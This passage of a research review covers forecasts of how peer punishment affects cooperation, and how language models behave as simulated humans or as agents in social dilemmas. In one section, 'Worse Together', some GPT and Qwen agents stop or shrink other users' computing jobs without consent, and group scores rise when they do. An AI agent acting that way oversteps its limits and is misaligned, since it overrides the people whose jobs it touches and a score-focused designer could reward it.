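The forecasters were 500 laypeople and 53 academics. The most successful model was an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero to avoid overfitting. It included every two-way combination of features, so the effect of one feature could depend on another. The table gives typical errors in percentage points of efficiency. The share of variance explained compares each forecast with always predicting the average from the learning wave, and is negative when the forecast does worse.

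| Forecast | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.5 | 53% |
| Ordinary regression | 5.2 | 38% |
| Random forest | 5.4 | 33% |
| Neural network | 5.8 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 6.3 | 8% |
| Laypeople's average forecast | 6.4 | 5% |
| Academics' average forecast | 6.5 | 2% |
| Average from the learning wave | 6.6 | 0% |
| Assuming punishment has no effect | 7.1 | −16% |

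None of the 553 individual forecasters beat the elastic net, although the best layperson came close, with a standardised error score of −0.334 compared with −0.336 (lower is better). The elastic net's lead over the academics' average forecast is uncertain because there were only 20 experiments to predict. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in typical error runs from −0.10 to 3.71 points and just includes zero. For laypeople, it runs from 0.03 to 3.86.

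The elastic net's 53% may also be a slight overestimate, because it is the best of five results. The neural network had a slightly smaller error than the elastic net in tests on the learning data that held out a tenth of the pairs at a time. Someone who had chosen the neural network for that reason would have explained 23% of the variance in the new experiments.

The models had learned from 150 pairs of games played under the same procedures, while the forecasters had only an introduction to the game and their own knowledge, so the contest does not show that academics know little about punishment. Only six of the 53 academics came from the team's direct invitations to people who had written papers on public goods games. The others came from a general pool of social scientists and received no payment from the team. Still, the academics' average forecast was barely better than giving the same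 answer for every game, so knowing which features matter was not enough for them to predict how the features combine.

Predicting the result for a single group is much harder. In the tests on the learning data, where most conditions had one group, all five models had typical errors of about 13 points. If an organisation introduces punishment in one team, the forecast for that team is therefore likely to be less accurate than the table suggests.

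### Which features mattered

To find out which features the elastic net relied on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the validation experiments and measured how much the error grew. Shuffling communication increased the error by 60%, framing by 18%, length by 11.5% and the availability of rewards by 4.6%. Contribution type ranked between framing and length. Communication was the most important feature in all five models, but the order of the other features varied.

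When punishment was allowed, groups that could communicate were consistently more efficient. Talking may help players agree on how much everyone should contribute and avoid punishing the same person too much, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

The 60% may partly reflect communication's ordinary effect on cooperation, rather than its effect on how well punishment works. Communication raises cooperation even without punishment, so it helps to predict how well any group will do. The model could in principle separate the two effects, because its inputs included the efficiency without punishment. But in the learning wave that figure usually came from a single group, so it was a noisy measure of how well groups do in that game.

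The effects of most other important features depended on one another. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings. Opt-out framing doesn't change the payoffs, but it improved the effect of punishment when players could contribute any amount and worsened it when they had to contribute all or nothing.

The finding about length is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne experiment, where anonymous punishment became profitable over time even without chat. One possible reason is that the Melbourne students contributed little without punishment, so they had much more to gain from slowly building up cooperation.

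The cost and strength of punishment hardly mattered to the model's predictions. Shuffling the values of strength relative to cost barely changed the prediction error. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the social setting may matter more than the details of the punishment, but they acknowledge that the model may have picked up quirks in these features from the learning data.

### What this means for simulated sanctions

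A simulation that varies only the size of a penalty and the cost of imposing it would explore two of the least informative features in this experiment. If its agents respond only to payoffs, it would also miss the two most important features, which are whether players can chat and whether their coins start in their own accounts or in the fund. Neither feature changes the payoffs, so a logit model based on payoffs would predict no effect from either.

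The size of a fine may still matter when an authority imposes it, because an inspector's checks and fines create the same expected penalty whatever the players think of one another. In peer punishment, the players themselves choose how often to punish. If they punish less often when each punishment is harsher, doubling its strength may leave the total penalty almost unchanged.

To simulate peer punishment, a modeller needs a second choice rule that gives the probability that one agent will punish another. The data from the 16 cities suggest that this probability should depend on how much the target gave compared with the punisher, and on whether the punisher was punished in the previous round. The modeller could estimate separate rules for groups with and without chat, then predict efficiency in the 20 validation experiments. Because the data are public, the modeller can compare the simulation's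 error with the elastic net's error of 4.5 points.

Simulated agents can also miss strategies that nobody gave them. In one learning game, 15 players used the chat to organise a reward ring, spending all their coins each round on rewarding one another. A coin spent on rewards could give the recipient more than one coin, and the group reached an efficiency of 27, compared with 1 for full cooperation without rewards. The researchers excluded the game as an outlier, but it would be an important warning for someone designing a real institution.

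### Where the results may not apply

The participants were online workers, 91% of them from the platform Prolific. Those from Prolific lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, spoke fluent English and had completed more than 50 earlier tasks there. The stakes were low, since 300 coins were worth a dollar. People might punish or retaliate differently when more money is at stake or when they have to keep working together afterwards.

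Alsobay and colleagues expect both the model and the academics to do worse in other populations. This is likely, because punishment had very different effects across the 16 cities even though the game was the same. The features that matter could also change. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, studied two games in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Punishment reduced cooperation in the usual linear game, but it raised contributions and welfare when the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. All 360 conditions used linear games.

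Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the experiment's designers, warns in the MIT Sloan statement of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting where they plan to act.

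## AI models as simulated participants and as participants themselves

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play social dilemma games because the rules, the history of play and the possible answers fit into a text prompt. Some researchers use a language model instead of a fitted choice rule to simulate people and find out how a human group would behave. Others want to predict how AI agents themselves will behave, because people now let agents book appointments or share a computing budget on their behalf.

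Using an AI model to simulate people requires different evidence from predicting how the model itself will behave. A simulated participant is useful only if it chooses as people do, so researchers have to compare its choices with human data. To predict an AI agent's choices, they can experiment on the same model that people will use. A model that always defects would be a poor substitute for people, but its choices would still be good evidence of its own behaviour.

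### From a prompt to a probability

A language model does not by itself remember earlier calls, so the researcher's program writes a new prompt for each decision. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The prompt tells the agent that it is a volunteer in an experiment, that its goal is to maximise its own earnings, and what each combination of choices pays. After the first round, the prompt also lists what each neighbour chose and earned. Some versions add a persona, such as a high school student. The choices are labelled "green" and "brown" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", which makes the model less likely to recognise the game from its training data.

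The model calculates a score for each possible next word. If it can answer only "green" or "brown", the cooperation probability is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−score difference/temperature))

This is the logit rule with a choice sensitivity (lambda) of 1/temperature, and the researcher sets the temperature. If "green" scores 2 points higher, the model cooperates with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at 0.5. Unlike payoffs, the scores come from the text the model learned from and from later training to be a helpful assistant, so the difference between them need not rise when cooperation pays more. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, which changes the scores, so researchers usually estimate the probability by asking the same question many times.

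Raising the temperature makes each agent less predictable, but agents with the same model and prompt still have the same probability of cooperating. To get different types of player, researchers have to vary the prompts, personas or models.

### Tests against human play

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and asked it to maximise its total points. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner (92 people) and 28.5% when partners changed (96 people). Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon in more than 87% of rounds. Each result seems to come from a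 single run of 100 rounds, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Larger models have similar problems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that first-round contributions in a public goods game were close to people's for eight of eleven models, but final-round contributions were close for none. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less. Under a simple conditional-cooperator rule, contributions in the same game fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, which is a steeper decline than in many human experiments but in the same direction.

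In the network study, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine open models on a grid of 625 players, most with four neighbours. They chose Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average cooperation rate was closest to people's, so its match with people on that grid is not an out-of-sample test. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. The table compares average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in parentheses.

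| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours, reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The simulated players were more alike than real people in every condition. In two of the four conditions, a population of identical players who cooperated at random came closer to the human spread than Llama 4 did, although these players were given the true human average. Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose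 at random reduced this difference to about 26 points.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether models reason about other players as people do. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and so on. In one game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22. People average about 37. The largest model tested, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 at every temperature.

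Teo also ran the four-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4 under 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording, with 24 groups in each. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally did not contribute less when told in the prompt that the round was the last.

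Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each kind of game instead of updating their beliefs. The lack of a decline is better evidence that the models don't update their beliefs than that they retrieve a fixed level of reasoning. In a linear public goods game, a selfish player at level 1 or above contributes nothing, so differences in level cannot explain different positive contributions. The models are also small and date from 2024. Teo reports that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 25 models and 38 games, found that more capable models do defect in the last round.

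People also respond to risk, and newer models did badly at this. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five commercial models. They used the rules of the original experiment with people, in which six players with 40 units each had to contribute 120 in total to avoid the risk of losing the rest. If everyone contributes an equal share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, a player keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, and 4 when it is 90%. Human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

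The original prompt called the fund a "climate account" and said the group must reach its target. A second version used neutral words and told the model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of a possible 40.

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
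|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Strong risk aversion could explain why models contribute the same amount at 10% and 90% risk, but not why they contribute when there is no risk, since those contributions benefit nobody. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy had the higher average payoff, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet they still contributed almost the same amount at every level. A model's correct explanation of a game is therefore poor evidence of how it will play.

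### Why a matching average does not justify testing a new rule

A model used to compare institutions needs to predict correctly how changing a rule affects cooperation. A model that always predicted a 42% chance of cooperation would match people's average across fixed and changing partners, but it would also predict that no rule makes a difference. The studies above allow several comparisons of such effects.

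| Change of rule | Effect on people | Effect on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of changing partners (Phi, in Gao and Raffo) | +28 points | −22 points |
| Fixed instead of reshuffled neighbours, grid (Llama 4) | +8 points | +5 points |
| Fixed instead of reshuffled neighbours, unequal numbers of neighbours (Llama 4) | +8 points | −5 points |
| Adding peer punishment (Qwen 2.5, in Teo) | About +12 tokens in the final round | −0.3 to −2.3 tokens |

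Phi, another of Gao and Raffo's five models, cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, almost the reverse of the human rates. Averaging the two conditions hides this, because Phi's overall rate differs from people's by only about 3 percentage points. A designer who used Phi to decide whether to keep partners together would choose the wrong rule. The comparison is imperfect because the changing partner in the simulation was an agent without memory, unlike the human partners.

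The punishment result is the most worrying for institutional design. Punishing cost the same in Teo's simulations as in the human experiments. Several models punished high contributors more than low ones, even in the first round, when revenge could not have been the reason. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its contributions still did not rise. Teo's program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

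### Models that learn from people's choices

The best results come from models given human data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The result, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task. Much of this evidence comes from predicting a person's next choice from their real choices so far, which is easier than predicting a whole game between simulated players.

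Data about particular people can also help. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with about 1,000 Americans, and *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) cites the agents' success in predicting those people's behaviour in experiments. The agents matched the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. They did less well in economic games, with a correlation of 0.66 after a similar adjustment for the participants' own consistency.

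For comparing institutions, it matters more whether a model can predict a treatment's effect. In a 2024 version of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in 70 American survey experiments. The correlation was just as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained. A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it could still have got their sizes wrong. Survey experiments also do not involve players repeatedly reacting to each other.

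*General Social Agents* (2025) is the most direct test in new games. The researchers gave agents instructions based on theories of strategic reasoning, and selected these instructions using human data from a few related games. In 1,500 games drawn from a population of more than 880,000 new ones, the agents predicted people's play better on average than both game-theoretic equilibria and the same language model without the instructions. This shows that a language model can help predict behaviour under unfamiliar rules, at least when the new games resemble the ones used to build the agents.

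Some studies with poor overall results also have encouraging findings. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would give, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. Combining agents with different settings raised the spread of choices from 0.11 to 0.18, compared with 0.20 for people. Simulations can therefore produce realistic responses to others and a realistic mix of players separately, but neither guarantees realistic play over ten rounds.

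*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* checks its simulated agents against a public goods experiment and then adds a discussion before each round, which raised cooperation further. People also tend to cooperate more when they can talk, so the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size needs to be tested with human groups. Koster and colleagues, who used neural networks trained on people's choices, ran that kind of test for their redistribution rules.

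### AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, measured how often AI agents cooperate when they are the participants and get no special encouragement. They asked nine models to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten answers per model for each version of the prompt. All except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Ten defections out of ten are consistent with a true cooperation probability of up to about 26%, but because eight models showed the same pattern, near-total defection is the most likely interpretation.

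The researchers then told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and began always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never cooperated above that level.

Similarity can matter because an agent's own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Suppose an agent playing a game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 treats a similarity of b as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If it assumes that the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate when b is above 33%. If it assumes that the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 3b but defecting is worth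 b + 5(1 − b), so b must be above 71%. The models' written reasoning contained both assumptions, though the first was more common. Critics of this reasoning object that choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to cooperate.

The effect may be hard to use safely. Cooperation hardly depended on which test the similarity score came from, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores. An exploitative agent could therefore gain by exaggerating its similarity to others. Similarity also produced much less cooperation in games with more than two players.

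The same models can defect, as in these results, and cooperate excessively, as in other studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 defected in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet contributed 21 and 37 of their 40 units in the collective-risk game with no risk, where contributing is just as costly to the giver. A cooperation probability therefore applies to a model in a particular game with a particular prompt, and a designer cannot assume it holds in another setting.

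Reasoning before answering tends to make models less cooperative, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better group member. In a public goods experiment by Li and Shirado (2025), GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and o1, an early reasoning model, in 20%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in repeated public goods games in which each agent could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Reasoning models such as o1 often chose to free ride, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high.

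### Punishment and learning among artificial players

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the models chose for themselves whether to cooperate. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a strategy into each agent's prompt. Eight agents ate in two groups, and each group split its bill, so ordering the expensive meal counted as defection. Some agents always cooperated and punished defectors, and others defected until someone punished them. "Moralists" also punished anyone who failed to punish. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of a more successful agent, with a probability given by a logit formula.

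Punishment helped cooperation spread, as in an earlier mathematical model. This shows that language models can follow such strategies in a conversation-like setting. It is weak evidence that they would punish without being told to, because three of the four strategies required the agent to cooperate from the start and the fourth to cooperate after its first punishment.

Some artificial players have no language at all and learn only from payoffs. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with Q-learning, a method that economists use to study whether pricing software might learn to collude. The algorithm keeps a value for each action after each possible outcome of the previous round, and updates it after every choice:

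new value = old value + learning rate × (payoff + delta × best value next round − old value)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries another at random. Unlike the experience-weighted attraction model, it includes the value of later rounds, so it can learn that it will lose future cooperation if it defects now.

The game had T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The researchers combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four continuation probabilities (delta = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 treatments, and significantly more in eight. The gap was clear where cooperation was risky. With R = 32, for instance, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if delta is at least 0.72, and is risk dominant only above 0.82. At low values of R and delta, some people cooperated but the algorithms never did. However, algorithms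 with more exploration cooperated more than people when both R and delta were very high, so whether people or algorithms cooperate more depends partly on settings that the programmer chooses.

People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. People mostly used tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, or grim trigger. Algorithms that always trained with the same partner also used tit-for-tat, but rarely grim trigger. Some of them learned a strategy that cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of all rounds. When the algorithms changed partners during training, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. These differences matter to anyone who plans to introduce a new partner or a penalty, but an average cooperation rate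 of 50% would not show them.

### Agents that share a resource

AI agents often work for different people who need the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 such scenarios, usually with 20 runs each. It compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows the percentage of the best possible value that two Claude models achieved when users shared a limited computing budget.

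| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. The problem seems to be that no agent takes responsibility for deciding which jobs come first, rather than free riding, since an agent that does nothing also neglects its own user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents sometimes stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Groups usually scored higher when this happened, so a designer who looked only at the group's score would reward it.

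Changing the rules helped a lot. Adding a leader who ranked the jobs by value raised the Claude teams' performance above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients in a full calendar. Three written instructions, such as to book a patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Messages between agents did not always help. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without them, perhaps because the agents could already share notes in the patients' records.

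These experiments test institutions on the same agents the institutions would govern, so they don't depend on whether a simulated person resembles a real one. The results still depend on which other models are in the group. In the collective-risk game, groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six players with Qwen3-235B, which usually gives nothing in the last round, only 11 of 30 groups reached it.

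Another difficulty is that copies of the same model may not choose independently. In a volunteer's dilemma, five people who each independently help with probability 29% have an 82% chance of producing at least one volunteer, but five copies that always make the same choice have only a 29% chance. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a remedy. Groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average for GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

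The researchers used the same prompts in both cases and changed only which agents were grouped together. The most common option also received nearly the same share of Sol's requests, 74% with common numbers and 73% with different ones. A model that predicted each agent's choice perfectly but assumed the agents chose independently would have missed the difference between the two arrangements.

### When people know that others may use AI

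AI can also change how people treat one another. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had participants play the one-shot, four-player public goods game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In two of the treatments, participants could not use AI themselves. They gave 9.53 tokens on average when they knew that nobody in their group could use it, and 7.39, or 22% less, when they knew that other members might. (The paper reports a 29% reduction, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure.) People still made the final decisions in both treatments.

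The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, so participants seem to have followed similar rules but seen the situation differently. They felt more distant from members who might use AI and thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. A model that includes perceived norms could represent this effect, while one that includes only payoffs would predict no change. The experiment does not establish that the change in perceived norms caused the lower contributions.

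Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what people know. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated more with bots than with other people, but no longer did so once they learned that they were playing with a bot. In another experiment, giving one player an AI assistant did not significantly change overall cooperation, although the other player saw the assisted one as less warm. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave rather than on whether they are human. Players in a one-shot game see no behaviour before they choose, so the possibility of AI use may affect their choices more than it would after several rounds together.
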